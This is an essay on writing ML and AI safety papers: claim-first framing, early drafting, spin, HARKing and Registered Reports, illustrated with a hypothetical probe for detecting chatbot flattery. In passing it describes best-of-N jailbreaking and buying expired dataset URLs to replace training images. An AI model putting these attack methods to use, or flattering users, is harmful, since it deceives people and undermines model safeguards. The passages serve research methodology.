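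The participants may also have been unusually hard to persuade, because the researchers recruited them at lectures on evidence-based medicine and how to assess research critically. Wager and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have skipped the second title, having just read a similar abstract. They did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed, because nobody had published a similar study. They conclude that their experiment neither supports nor challenges the bans, though it may reassure editors a little.

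A title that states a result can still be inaccurate. Wager and colleagues describe Goodman's survey of clinical trials with active verbs in their titles. Of 24 reports whose title used "prevent", 8 had found only that a disease became less common. An author who wants a short, confident title may be tempted to leave out a word needed for accuracy.

Studies of citations don't settle which kind of title attracts readers. *Title does matter* found that articles in medical laboratory journals received more citations if their titles stated the result. It also describes a study by Jamali and colleagues of 2,172 articles in medicine and the life sciences, which found fewer downloads and citations for such titles. Neither study assigned titles at random, and authors with a striking result may be more likely to put it in the title.

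Medical researchers have more evidence that authors misuse prominent positions such as the title and abstract. They call reporting "spin" when it emphasises a treatment's benefits although the main result isn't statistically significant, or distracts readers from an inconclusive result, whether or not the authors meant to mislead. According to *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, the first systematic study of spin, in 2010, found misleading conclusions in over half of the trials with non-significant results that it examined.

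*Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* looked for spin in 93 reports of cardiovascular trials whose main result was not significant. Spin appeared in 11% of titles, 41% of abstract results sections and 48% of abstract conclusions. The results section focused on a significant secondary outcome in 13 abstracts and on a subgroup of patients in 10.

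Someone who reads only the abstract would often get too favourable an impression of these treatments. Reading the conclusion too wouldn't help much, because 54% of the conclusions also contained spin. These figures come from checking texts, not testing readers, so they don't show how many people the spin misled. But *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* points out that clinicians, policymakers and patients often rely heavily on abstracts and conclusions because full papers take time to read and aren't always accessible.

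More people read a claim that comes first, so a misleading one does more harm there. Putting the claim first also makes it easier to check if the same paragraph contains the main comparison. The heart trials show the value of checking that an abstract gives the result for the outcome the researchers set out to measure, even when a different outcome looks better.

### What a direct test would involve

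The missing experiment would not be difficult to run, but it might need many readers. The probe team could write a four-page report in two versions, one with the claim first and the other with the claim after the account of the experiments. Both would have the same figure, and their wording would differ only in linking phrases. Readers would get five minutes and then answer questions such as whether they would use the probe on a chatbot that gives tax advice.

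If each reader sees only one version, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d requires roughly 16 divided by d squared readers per group. Detecting an effect of about 0.7, like the one on the slide essays, would take about 33 readers per group. Detecting an effect of 0.2, like the one in the economists' ratings, would take about 400. The economics study could use only 30 judges because each read ten papers, so researchers could compare ratings from the same judge and cancel out differences between strict and lenient judges.

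The test should also include a report with a serious flaw, such as a badly set up baseline. If readers of the claim-first version understood more but missed the flaw more often, the advice would have a drawback that none of these experiments measured. Ernst would expect those readers to notice the flaw more often, because knowing the point early lets them judge each piece of evidence against it.

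The results from midwifery students and engineering undergraduates don't apply directly to machine learning or AI safety researchers. The students were learning unfamiliar material, while a researcher choosing which of 50 new papers to open already knows the terms and wants to find out quickly what is new. The small reader test by Liao and colleagues did use computer science papers, but it tested hedging, not the order of information. For machine learning and AI safety, the advice to put the claim first still rests on practitioners' experience.

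## How does drafting the claims early change the research?

Researchers can write a claim down before they know whether it is true. When they try to state it precisely, they notice a comparison they haven't made, a control they forgot, or a test set that is too small. If they notice this in the first month of a project, they can still run the experiment, but in the last week they can only weaken the claim.

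### A sentence with blanks

A paper proposing a detection method can start from one sentence: "Method M detects __ in __ models with accuracy __, against __ for the best alternative, and holds on __." Each blank marks an experiment the team still has to run or a decision it has to make first.

The hypothetical probe team learned only late, from a colleague's question, that its flattery probe fails on new topics but a language-model judge does not. Suppose the team had drafted its claim in the first week.

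| Blank | What the team has to decide | What it then has to run |
|---|---|---|
| detects __ | What counts as flattery, and who says so | Two people label the same 200 answers, to see how often they agree |
| in __ models | Whether the claim concerns one chatbot or several | The main test again on a second chatbot |
| with accuracy __ | How accurate the probe has to be to matter | A test set large enough to show it |
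| against __ | What a developer would use without the probe | A language-model judge with a carefully written prompt |
| holds on __ | How real conversations differ from the training data | A test on topics left out of training |

The last two rows would have changed the project, because the team would have known within a week or two that the judge was strong and that the probe did not carry over to new topics. They could then have spent the remaining months training on a wider range of topics, instead of listing the lack of that experiment as a known weakness.

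Researchers can easily fill the blank for the best alternative with a poor baseline. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda warns that a competing method can look weak until someone tunes it or improves its prompt, and that researchers naturally put more effort into their own new technique than into a boring baseline. A team that names its baseline in the first week at least has time to improve it.

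A guess at the accuracies also determines how large the test must be. For two accuracies p and q, an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold takes about 7.84 × (p(1−p) + q(1−q)) / (p−q)² answers. If the team expects 82% for the probe and 79% for the judge, it needs about 2,700. If it expects only 67% for the judge, it needs about 130. If both methods mark the same answers, fewer are usually enough. To keep experiments fast, Perez suggests cutting test sets to 1,000 examples or even 300, which is enough to detect the larger gap but not the smaller one.

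Peyton Jones similarly wants a paper's contributions to be refutable. His example is an imaginary system called WizWoz. "We have used WizWoz in practice" is too vague to refute, so he prefers a sentence saying that the authors used it to build a text editor half the length of the Java version. Supporting that claim requires a Java version to measure, so authors who draft it early know that they have to find or build one.

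The template suits projects that compare methods. Nanda advises beginners to choose projects whose narrative will be fairly obvious from the start, such as one method beating the best existing method on a given measure. A claim about causes needs different blanks. The probe team suspects that its probe learned the training topics instead of flattery, and could write: "Training on ten more topics raises accuracy on new topics from 61% to __, while the same number of extra answers on the old topics raises it to __." The second half is a control. Without it, the team couldn't tell whether the gain came from more varied topics or just more data, and it's easy to forget until someone tries to write the sentence.

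### Writing the paper before the research

Peyton Jones recommends writing the paper after having the idea but before doing the research, whereas most researchers write it last. He argues that this forces authors to be clear, shows them what they don't yet understand, and gives other people something to criticise. They needn't know exactly what their main idea is when they start writing, as long as they know by the end. He would write the list of contributions first, so that the rest of the paper has to substantiate it.

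The Harvard chemist George Whitesides gave his students similar instructions in a 1989 handout, which a journal later published. *Whitesides' Group* (Whitesides, 2004) describes a paper as a structure for planning research in progress. The student writes an outline early and keeps rewriting it, so it starts as mostly a plan and ends as mostly an outline of the finished paper. It consists of figures, tables and equations, with very little text. Where data are missing, the student marks the place, describes how the results will probably look, and says what they would mean if the hypothesis is correct. Whitesides tells students not to wait for complete data, because he thinks no project is ever complete.

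The most detailed procedure for drafting early comes from medical research. In *Writing a Scientific Paper Prior to the Research*, Babbs and Tacker (1985) recommend writing a "zeroth draft" of the whole paper before the main study begins. They point out that most of a paper doesn't depend on the results. Their example is the introduction to a study of dog bites in children, which the researchers could have written entirely in advance. Drafting the introduction requires the researcher to read the literature, which may already answer the question.

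For the results section, the researcher draws graphs of invented data and asks whether real data that looked like that would be convincing. Babbs and Tacker say this often reveals which control groups the study needs. The table headings then show what to record, and the blank tables can serve as data sheets during the experiment.

They also want a short discussion paragraph for each possible outcome. The probe team would need one for a win by the probe, one for a win by the judge and one for a tie. In the paragraph about a tie, the team might argue that the probe is still worth using because it reads numbers that the chatbot computes anyway, so it adds almost no running time. To write that, the team has to time both methods, which takes a few minutes during the experiment, while reconstructing the times afterwards is tedious.

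Each outcome also needs what Babbs and Tacker call a punchline, one or two sentences that a review article could quote. If some reasonable outcome wouldn't produce one, they suggest redesigning the study, and they doubt that a study without a good punchline is worth doing. They add that researchers who would be satisfied with any outcome aren't tempted to bias the data.

Before starting a project, Carlini often imagines that every experiment turns out exactly as he wants and drafts just the conclusion he could then write. If he could only repeat the results, he drops the project. "Developers can now catch flattery on any topic at almost no cost" would probably pass this test, but "Our probe is two points more accurate than the last one" would fail because it only restates a result.

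Carlini considers only the best outcome, while Babbs and Tacker consider all of them, probably because a failed study wastes more effort in clinical research. A clinical study takes months and needs patients, so every likely result should be worth having. Carlini can often test an idea with a small prototype, and he starts about five times as many papers as he finishes. He begins with the part most likely to fail, because working on the parts he already knows how to solve would teach him nothing about the idea. Under his rule, the probe team would start with the blank in the template that looks hardest to fill, which is the last one. A rough test on a hundred or so answers about unfamiliar topics would have been enough to show a problem.

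None of these authors compared projects that began with a draft against projects that didn't. The nearest evidence concerns preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, surveyed 355 researchers and found their experiences and expectations mostly positive. Respondents believed that preregistration improves the quality of their projects or probably would. According to the paper's subtitle, it also means more work. Of the 355, 299 had already used preregistration, so people who tried it and liked it are probably overrepresented, and the survey measured opinions about quality rather than quality itself. A preregistration is also stricter than a draft, which the team can rewrite every week.

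### Starting after the first results

Other advisers want some results first. Wilke (2013), in *When should you stop doing science and start writing a paper?*, says to start writing as soon as there is at least one result. In his experience, most graduate students expect to do the science first and write it up afterwards, and many then struggle to finish because they can't convince themselves they have done enough. Whitesides, in slides for a talk, *Writing a Scientific Paper*, says to start an outline at the same point.

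Nanda starts later still, a month before a deadline. He puts a phase of understanding first and thinks a paper can begin once the researcher has learned something insightful that other people could follow. He drafts the figures before the prose, and at that stage asks whether the results convincingly support the narrative and what is missing. He admits that researchers can't always have the results ready in advance, but says the process goes much better if they do.

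Perez allows two to four weeks or more for a paper, and expects first-time authors to need the longer end. Much of that time goes on experiments. After getting its main results, a team may realise, while trying to make a point clearly, that it hasn't run the experiments that would settle it. He recommends designing frequent experiments to take no more than about 16 hours, so that the researcher can run one overnight, study it in the morning and prepare the next during the day. At that pace, a team can run up to 30 rounds of experiments in a month and seven in a week. A team that starts writing a week before the deadline can probably fill one or two gaps if nothing breaks.

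### The weekly version

A team that meets its supervisor every week can draft its claims in small pieces without ever deciding to start the paper. Besides his running document, Perez likes slides for the weekly meeting that show the plots and tables the researcher wants to discuss, followed by a ranked list of next steps. He wants the list even from someone who is unsure what to do, because the others in the meeting know the project less well and find it easier to rank suggestions than to think of them. He asks junior collaborators for a short written update after every full day of work on what they did, what they will do next and what is blocking them.

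Chua and Hughes, in *Tips On Empirical Research Slides*, describe these meetings from the supervised researcher's side. Hughes works under Perez, and Chua under another safety researcher, Owain Evans. On their first slide, they recap what the last meeting decided and say whether the new experiments worked. If the experiments worked, the supervisor will think about controls, sanity checks and other settings to test, and if not, about what went wrong.

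The slides also need enough detail for someone to challenge the result. Chua and Hughes always include the prompt and show error bars of 1.96 times the standard error. If a method is right on 8 answers out of 10, the result is 80% plus or minus 25 points. The upper end is above 100%, so the formula doesn't work with so few answers, and anyone looking at the slide can see that the team needs more. They also keep backup slides for questions they expect, including simple baselines that could invalidate the result.

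Chua at first spent one or two days making slides for a meeting, and now needs about half a day. While making them, he would notice that his error bars were too wide or that he had no control condition, and he could improve the experiment before anyone else saw it. His account suggests that much of the benefit of making the slides went to him. One commenter on the post thought that rough slides were fine and that nobody should spend an hour to save the audience five minutes, which is fair if the slides only serve the audience.

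Chua and Hughes also recommend showing the current story of the paper at each meeting and revising it as results arrive, because teams often leave this too late. In week three, the probe team might show "Flattery probes work on __ topics, and beat a judge by __". If both blanks are still there in week five, their supervisor will ask about them.

### Why supervisors prefer to correct an outline

Nanda says commenting on bullet points is faster, and Whitesides gives a second reason to settle the outline first. Once he and a student agree on it, they can put the text together fairly easily, but until then "any text is useless". Reaching agreement usually takes four or five rounds, often with new experiments in between, and he may sketch a single figure five to ten times.

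A mistake is also easier to see in an outline. Under "Results", the probe team might write "Probe 82%, judge 79%, familiar topics only", and a supervisor can object to the last three words within seconds. In a full draft, the claim could be on page one, the restriction to familiar topics on page four, and the comparison on page six. The supervisor has to remember all three to spot the problem, and may spend the time correcting sentences instead. By then the student has also put weeks into those sentences and will be less willing to delete them.

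This only works if each line of the outline states a finding. Whitesides tells students to replace a heading such as "Measurement of Rates" with a statement of which rate falls and under what conditions. In *Writing a paper is like writing a proof*, Ting (2024) has authors choose their figures first and write four sentences about each, on what they asked, what they did, what they found and what it means. These sentences can later open paragraphs in the introduction, methods, results and discussion. If a student can't write the fourth sentence, the figure may not belong in the paper. Nanda tests every part of an outline by asking what would go wrong if he cut it.

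Researchers without a supervisor can get some of this help from each other. Nanda suggests that two people who are each writing a paper swap drafts, even if it leaves each with less time before the deadline.

An outline can't reveal every gap, though, because a short bullet can hide an argument that nobody has worked out. Ernst says that communicating an idea clearly is surprisingly difficult and forces authors to understand it more deeply. Nanda has often understood an idea properly only after writing it up. A team will therefore notice some missing experiments only when it writes full paragraphs, so it has reason to leave time for new experiments after the outline is settled.

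### What drafting too early can cost

A researcher who is looking for one result may overlook another. Yanai and Lercher tested this in *A hypothesis is a liability* (2020). They gave students invented data on 1,786 people, listing each person's body mass index and step count for one day. They asked one group to test three specific hypotheses and asked the other only what it concluded from the data. Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index saw a picture of a gorilla. Yanai and Lercher report in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that students without hypotheses were almost five times more likely to notice it.

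Critics replied in *The data-hypothesis relationship* that finding an irrelevant gorilla is hardly like making a discovery, and compared it to a meteorologist noticing a gorilla-shaped cloud. That objection is fair, because a picture hidden in a scatter plot has no bearing on steps or weight. But the experiment does show that people given specific tests to run often don't plot their data first. Doing so takes a minute and would have kept them from missing the gorilla.

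Perez's method for starting a project doesn't require a claim. He sends 10 to 100 messages to various chatbots to see whether a behaviour exists or an idea might work. If that isn't enough, he adds examples to the prompt, and he trains a model only after trying both. He wants to run as many quick experiments as possible, because the fifth or the twentieth idea on a list may be the first that works. If it were the twentieth, a team that drafted a paper for each idea would discard nineteen drafts.

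Some findings also come from looking at results in a new way. Perez worked on a paper about best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends a chatbot many variations of a harmful request until one gets through. His team found a regular mathematical trend in the success rate only after plotting its logarithm. Carlini had no attack in mind when he began studying a large public collection of images for training AI models. He noticed that some of the web addresses it pointed to had expired, so anyone could buy them and replace the images. A template written beforehand would probably not have included a place for either finding.

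Carlini also tells researchers to look for something interesting, important and new rather than start with the aim of writing a conference paper. This is compatible with drafting conclusions in advance because he uses the draft to decide whether a project is worth his time, not what it will find. Babbs and Tacker likewise leave room for preliminary experiments that follow the researcher's curiosity, and ask for the zeroth draft only before the full study.

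A sensible time to fill in the template is therefore just before the first time-consuming step. Sending fifty messages to a chatbot takes an afternoon, and a team learns more by sending them than by drafting a claim about the replies. Labelling 2,700 answers could take weeks, so the team should know beforehand which claim the labels are meant to test.

The draft has to change with the results. Whitesides tells students not to worry if their data test a different hypothesis better than the original one. He advises them to write both down and pick the best combination of hypothesis, objective and data, since the objectives of a finished paper often differ from those that justified starting the work. He calls much of good science "opportunistic and revisionist". Revising a project this way is reasonable, but readers will overrate the evidence if the paper presents the second hypothesis as a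 prediction.

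## Does writing towards a claim bias the result?

Near the end of a project, a researcher has dozens of results and room for only a few. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda suggests asking, among other questions, which result would be most exciting to show someone. The researcher then builds a claim on that result, collects the experiments that support it and moves the rest to an appendix. Each step is reasonable, but a result can be exciting because it is a fluke, and the later steps then take the evidence of that out of the main text. Nanda calls the temptation to ignore inconvenient results one of the main traps of looking for a great narrative.

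Other critics think the whole approach is mistaken. In *Science isn't storytelling*, Ritchie calls writing the conclusion first and then writing up only the results that relate to it a recipe for bad studies, and says a take-home message held in advance is "one of the most reality-distorting influences on our thinking". The UK Research Integrity Office's *Resisting the siren song of storytelling in science* similarly warns that authors who select take-home messages may pick the outcomes that suit a narrative they had already chosen. Both were criticising general advice on scientific writing, but Nanda's procedure also begins by choosing a message.

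### The best of twenty results

Suppose the probe and the language-model judge in the flattery project are equally accurate on every topic, but the team doesn't know this and compares them separately on 20 topics. Each comparison has a 5% chance of producing a p-value below .05 by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team could then write "Our probe and a judge differ in accuracy on medical questions (p = .03)", and the p-value would be calculated correctly. But a p-value describes one test that the team chose beforehand, and readers can't allow for the other 19 if the paper doesn't mention them.

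The chance of at least one false alarm in n independent tests at a threshold of α is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. Nanda advises scepticism about exploratory results that don't reach p < .001, because there are so many possible hypotheses. The table compares that threshold with the usual one.

| Tests of effects that don't exist | At least one p < .05 | At least one p < .001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.5% |
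| 20 | 64% | 2% |
| 60 | 95% | 6% |

These percentages are usually somewhat lower when tests share data, because the tests overlap. The stricter threshold works well for 20 tests, but a team that tries many prompts, layers and datasets can easily run more than 60.

Nanda notes that significance tests are fairly rare in machine learning, but choosing the best accuracy has the same effect. Suppose the team builds 20 versions of its probe, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on its own set of 1,000 answers. The standard error is about 1.3 points, and the best of 20 such scores is on average about 1.9 standard errors above the true accuracy. The team would therefore report about 82.4% for a probe that is no better than the other 19. In practice the versions would share a test set and make many of the same mistakes, so the overestimate would be smaller.

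### When the hypothesis comes second

One way of hiding this kind of selection is HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. The psychologist Norbert Kerr, who named the practice, defined it in *HARKing* (1998) as presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. His survey data suggested that at least some forms of it were common, though researchers widely considered them inappropriate.

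Bishop (2019), in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, calls forming a hypothesis from data a key part of the scientific process, but says researchers can't use the same data to test it. If the team decides from one comparison that its probe is special on medical questions, that comparison can't also test the claim, because the claim was chosen to fit it. The team would need new medical answers to test it.

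Bishop traces some of the practice to advice from senior researchers. The psychologist Daryl Bem told authors that they could write the article they had planned or "the article that makes the most sense now that you have seen the results", and that the second was correct. Kerr explained that HARKing is attractive because opening with a theory makes the article read like a good story, and fitting the theory to the results guarantees a happy ending.

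*When Does HARKing Hurt?* describes three forms of HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). An author can build a hypothesis from the results, or find one in the literature after seeing the results, and report it as a prediction. An author can also leave out an earlier hypothesis that the results failed to support. This last form is a particular risk when an author reduces a project to one to three claims, because a failed prediction looks like a detail that a short paper can omit.

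Bishop calculates how much such omissions can matter. In the example, an effect is as likely to exist as not, and each experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. A significant result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 0.80/0.05, or 16, and a null result divides them by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Three significant results and three null ones leave the odds at about 38 to 1 in favour. If four more null results went unreported, the odds given all ten results are about 13 to 1 against. Bishop's example concerns unpublished studies, but the arithmetic is the same for experiments that one team leaves out of a paper.

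Authors can bias a write-up towards its claim without being dishonest. For a year or two, Bishop gave talks citing three twin studies that found strong genetic effects on children's language problems, and forgot a fourth that disagreed, although she had collaborated with its authors. She cites the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who found that people's memory of a story becomes more coherent over time. After four months, the probe team could sincerely remember having suspected all along that medical questions would be different. People also judge omissions less harshly than fabrications, even when the omission does more damage.

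### The storytelling dispute

A short exchange in *Nature Methods* in 2013 was about the same temptation. In *Storytelling*, Krzywinski and Cairo (2013) advised scientists to organise their figures like a story, with a question, a conflict, a build-up and a resolution. They told authors to leave out detail that doesn't advance the plot and to resist the urge to show all their hard-won data. They wrote, "Inviting readers to draw their own conclusions is risky". Their main example, meant for the general public, shows cancer cases rising while deaths fall, then attributes much of the fall to the decline in smoking.

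Three months later, Yarden Katz, then a researcher at MIT, objected in *Against storytelling of scientific results* (Katz, 2013) that a good storyteller embellishes and conceals, and would plot data in the most persuasive way rather than the most informative. Most biology experiments allow several interpretations, but a story presents only one. Results that don't fit go into a supplement, where readers have to hunt for them, though anyone planning to build on the work may need them most. Katz also thought that stories affect which experiments get run, since researchers ask each other whether an experiment is important for their story. He called this a "dizzying circularity", because authors decide which findings they would like to reach before they have established any.

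One of Krzywinski and Cairo's own figures gives Katz some support. They take ten numbers (13, 53, 81, 29, 25, 22, 68, 62, 24 and 78) and group them as 0–30, 31–60 and 61–100 to convey that few values lie in the middle. The groups contain five, one and four numbers. Moving the boundaries to 25 and 75 makes the counts four, four and two, and the message disappears. Neither choice is wrong, but a reader who sees only the finished chart can't tell that the message depends on it. Krzywinski and Cairo do tell authors to be accurate and to provide enough support for the story, but that advice doesn't help here because both charts are accurate.

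Katz wanted scientists to write in terms of evidence and arguments, with varying degrees of certainty, and to discuss rival models openly. This is fairly close to what Nanda means by a narrative. Katz would presumably have little objection to a paper that opens with a claim and ties it to experiments, as long as it also reports what doesn't fit. He thought the only suitable kind of story was one about an unexpected discovery, which claim-first advisers usually tell authors to cut.

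Some of the later discussion was about the word "storytelling". NeuroDojo's *storytelling is dead long live narrative* (2014) suggests replacing it with "narrative", since stories and experiments are both about causes and their consequences. Online Journalism Blog's *No, I’m not abandoning the term “storytelling”, Alberto* (2017) reports that Cairo himself said that year that data journalism and data visualisation should abandon the term, and disagrees with him. Changing the word doesn't answer Katz's objection, because an account of causes and consequences can also leave out inconvenient steps.

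Sanes (2019), in *Tell me a story*, defends storytelling, arguing that it makes articles easier to understand. He accepts that scientists have to tell the truth, "a restriction story-tellers do not face". But the probe team's sentence about medical questions contains no false statement, so a rule against lying would not have prevented it. Bishop says people remember and understand a coherent account more easily than a list of facts, but that authors also have a duty to report all their analyses. She thinks editors and reviewers may now push too hard for good narratives.

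### Results when journals decide in advance

When a journal publishes a Registered Report, it reviews the question and methods and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results, so researchers have less freedom to choose a claim afterwards. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 Registered Reports in psychology that had appeared by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

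A rate of 96% is hard to explain without some kind of selection. If a supported hypothesis means a significant test, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, then at most 80% of results would be positive even if every hypothesis were true. To reach 96% without selection, psychologists would need to be right nearly every time and run much larger studies than they usually do. With the same 80% chance of detection, a rate of 44% would be expected if about half the hypotheses were true.

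The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from writing. Journals may have rejected negative results, authors may not have submitted them, and researchers may have tried several analyses or rewritten their hypotheses. Scheel and colleagues suggest only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly contributed. Authors also chose which format to use. If they used Registered Reports for riskier ideas, or to repeat findings they already doubted, that alone would lower the share of positive results. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, still found relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended, and set out to match each report with a similar ordinary article.

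If telepathy and the other supposed powers studied in parapsychology don't exist, about 5% of tests for them should be significant by chance. According to *Registered reports*, 8.4% of the 131 tests in the field's early Registered Reports were significant, with a plausible range of 4.0% to 16.8%, which is compatible with chance. In other papers in the field, 28.4% of 232 tests were significant, and a difference in topic did not explain the gap. If these powers don't exist, the 28.4% is an estimate of how often a field can get positive results when there is no real effect.

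Registering a study without a journal's commitment to publish it is a weaker safeguard. *Study preregistration* examined a registry run by a parapsychology unit and found significant results for 16% of 100 registered hypotheses, compared with 46.6% of 204 unregistered ones. Only 38 of the registry's 53 studies meant to confirm a hypothesis had posted results. If the other 15 mostly found no significant effect, the true share for registered studies is below 16%.

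*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity, which is evidence against some researchers' worry that registration makes science dull.

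### Is hidden hypothesising really harmful?

Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, doubts that HARKing does the damage people attribute to it. He argues that the twelve possible harms Kerr lists are misconceived, have other causes, lack evidence, or don't account for reviewers and readers being able to examine the materials and data themselves.

The Texas sharpshooter in *The Costs of HARKing* helps to judge that last argument. He fires at a barn wall, paints targets around the bullet holes and claims to be a good shot. His friends won't be fooled if they can see the whole wall and count the stray holes. Readers of a claim-first paper can't make the same check if it reports only the supporting experiments. Public code would help if it included the abandoned experiments, but the *FactReview* tests showed that it often doesn't run.

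Rubin's argument is strongest where authors release everything they tried, because a specialist could then count the tests, however the paper presents the order of events. Most readers will not count them and will assume that the paper includes roughly all the evidence.

### What Nanda asks authors to do

*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* gives four main replies to this objection. Authors should record which results they got before formulating the claim and which they got after, because a confirmed prediction is better evidence than a later interpretation. They should red-team their claim by assuming that the argument has a mistake or a hole and trying to find it. They should publish the limitations. Once they know the claim, they should also run a new, more decisive experiment if they have the time and computing power.

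The new experiment is the most effective of these against lucky results, because the team chooses its claim before collecting the data that tests it. If the probe team picks its most striking topic out of 20 and collects 1,000 new answers on that topic alone, a difference that doesn't exist has a 5% chance of passing the second test. The chance that the project ends with a false claim drops from 64% to about 3% (0.64 × 0.05). This only works if the team reports the second result whatever it is, and doesn't combine it with the first.

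Nanda supports his caution about weak p-values with a quotation saying that 74% of findings replicated when the original p-value was at most .005, and 28% when it was higher. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) reports these rates for 103 findings from four large projects that repeated published experiments. The quotation describes them as psychology findings, but 18 came from experimental economics and 21 from social science studies in *Science* and *Nature*. This error doesn't affect his point much, since the pattern was similar across the projects. However, none of the findings came from machine learning, and about a quarter of those with p-values of .005 or less still failed to replicate.

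The same data bear on how well red-teaming by colleagues might work. Before the replications were finished, researchers traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated. Only 3 of the 31 findings that the market expected to fail replicated, so outsiders were very good at recognising weak results. They were less reliable when they expected a finding to replicate, since about a third of those findings did not. The probe team should probably take doubts from three colleagues seriously, but give their approval less weight.

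Red-teaming can also help authors convince skeptical readers. When Nanda reads a bold claim, he assumes it is false and looks for holes. If he finds one that the authors haven't checked, he generally moves on, but if they anticipated it and ruled it out, he may find the paper very exciting. He also wants authors to say how they chose their examples and, ideally, to include some picked at random.

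### A correct prediction with the wrong explanation

Nanda's own failed prediction about a small network shows a limit of these safeguards. He had worked out an algorithm beforehand using representation theory, a branch of mathematics that describes symmetries with matrices. The evidence matched his algorithm, but the network used a different algorithm that also involved representation theory.

Nanda stated the hypothesis before the main evidence existed, as registration is meant to ensure, so this was not HARKing. Nor was it a lucky result from 20 tests. A Registered Report would have recorded the prediction, and the results would have confirmed it. But the true explanation predicted much the same evidence. If a result has a 95% chance of appearing under one explanation and a 90% chance under its rival, seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by only 95/90, or about 1.06, no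 matter how early the prediction was made.

People often choose evidence that can support a claim but not refute it. Bishop describes a test in which 84 scientists saw four cards marked 3, 8, red and blue, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other. They were asked which cards to turn over to test the rule that an even number always has red on its back. The answer is 8 and blue, because only those two can break the rule. Fewer than 10% chose that pair, and 8 and red was a more common choice, even though nothing on the back of the red card could refute the rule. Critics object that a strict rule about four cards is a poor model of real science, where evidence usually makes a theory more or less probable. Bishop still thinks scientists are worse at deciding what evidence to collect than at weighing evidence they already have.

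A team can guard against this by writing the best rival explanation next to each claim and asking what result would distinguish them. If the probe team claims that its probe detects flattery, the rival explanation is that it detects enthusiasm, so the team needs to test it on answers that are enthusiastic but honest. Bishop recommends testing a claim with several different methods and holding a "pre-mortem", in which colleagues meet before the study begins to discuss how it could fail. Both resemble Nanda's advice, but a pre-mortem happens early enough to change the experiment.

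### Who enforces the safeguards

Nanda's replies all rely on the author, the person who most wants the claim to be true, to decide what counts as a serious hole, how long to look for one, and whether a disappointing new experiment had a bug. A researcher may do this well in one project and badly the week before a deadline. Registration relies less on the author's self-discipline, because other people can compare the paper with a dated plan. A Registered Report also removes much of the reward for a positive result, because the journal agrees to publish before the results are known.

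It would be slow for much of the work in AI safety, where a team may run a new experiment every night and revise its question each morning. The team can get some of the same benefits with less work. It can set aside a test set, use other data to choose among its 20 versions, and run only the winner on the test set. Before that final run, it can save a dated copy of its claim and analysis plan to publish with the paper. If a colleague on another project keeps the test labels, the team can't quietly run the test a second time. The team can also report how many comparisons it made, which would take one line in an appendix and let readers repeat the 64% calculation with the real number.

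None of this makes a team publish a failure, and authors who have staked their reputation on a new method have a motive not to. That may be why the only study in the SMOTE review that found no advantage over simple baselines was the one with a registered protocol.

### Fixing the question without fixing the answer

Critics of take-home messages and advisers who favour early drafts can both be right, because a draft can commit a team to either a question or an answer. If the draft asks "Is the probe more accurate than a judge on topics it hasn't seen?", the team knows what to measure and which baseline to build, and can report either result. If the draft instead states "Our probe detects flattery on any topic" and the first test contradicts it, the team has a reason to look for a bug, change the prompt and try again.

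A team that looks for bugs only after disappointing results gives itself extra chances to succeed. If the probe has no real advantage and the team repeats the test on new data up to five times, stopping if it gets p < .05, its chance of a false success rises from 5% to 23%. A team that has fixed only the question should check a pleasing result as carefully as a disappointing one, for example by deciding on the checks before seeing the number.

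UKRIO recommends writing the research questions, earlier findings and methods before the results and discussion. A paper written in this order can still open with its claim. A team that drafts a sentence with blanks for the accuracies has mostly committed to a question, but it starts to commit to an answer if it pencils in the numbers it hopes for without also writing down what it would say if the judge won.

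A team can also put a post-hoc claim first without misleading anyone, as long as they explain in the opening how the claim arose. The probe team might write: "Our flattery probe is more accurate than a language-model judge on medical questions (81% vs. 75%). We did not predict this. We noticed it when we compared the two on 20 topics, and the figures come from 1,000 medical answers we collected afterwards."

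## When should a write-up not open with its claim?

Carlini tells authors to state their result plainly in the abstract, but he thought an early statement would fail for some papers. In the hardest cases, he says, readers would dismiss the idea as "heresy", so the author has to lead them to it. His example papers open closer to their claims than his account suggests.

### When the claim accuses the reader

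One example is a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine learning system fail, such as a slightly altered photograph that an image classifier gets wrong. Carlini says he wanted to convey that testing a defence is hard, that almost everyone gets it wrong, and that the reader probably will too. He expected readers who met this claim in the introduction to think "well, not me" and stop listening, so he wanted them to reach the conclusion themselves from the evidence.

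*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says in its abstract that testing defences has proven extremely difficult and that other researchers quickly show most proposed defences to be incorrect. The introduction supports this with 17 citations. The two sections leave out only the warning that the reader's own defence will probably be shown incorrect too.

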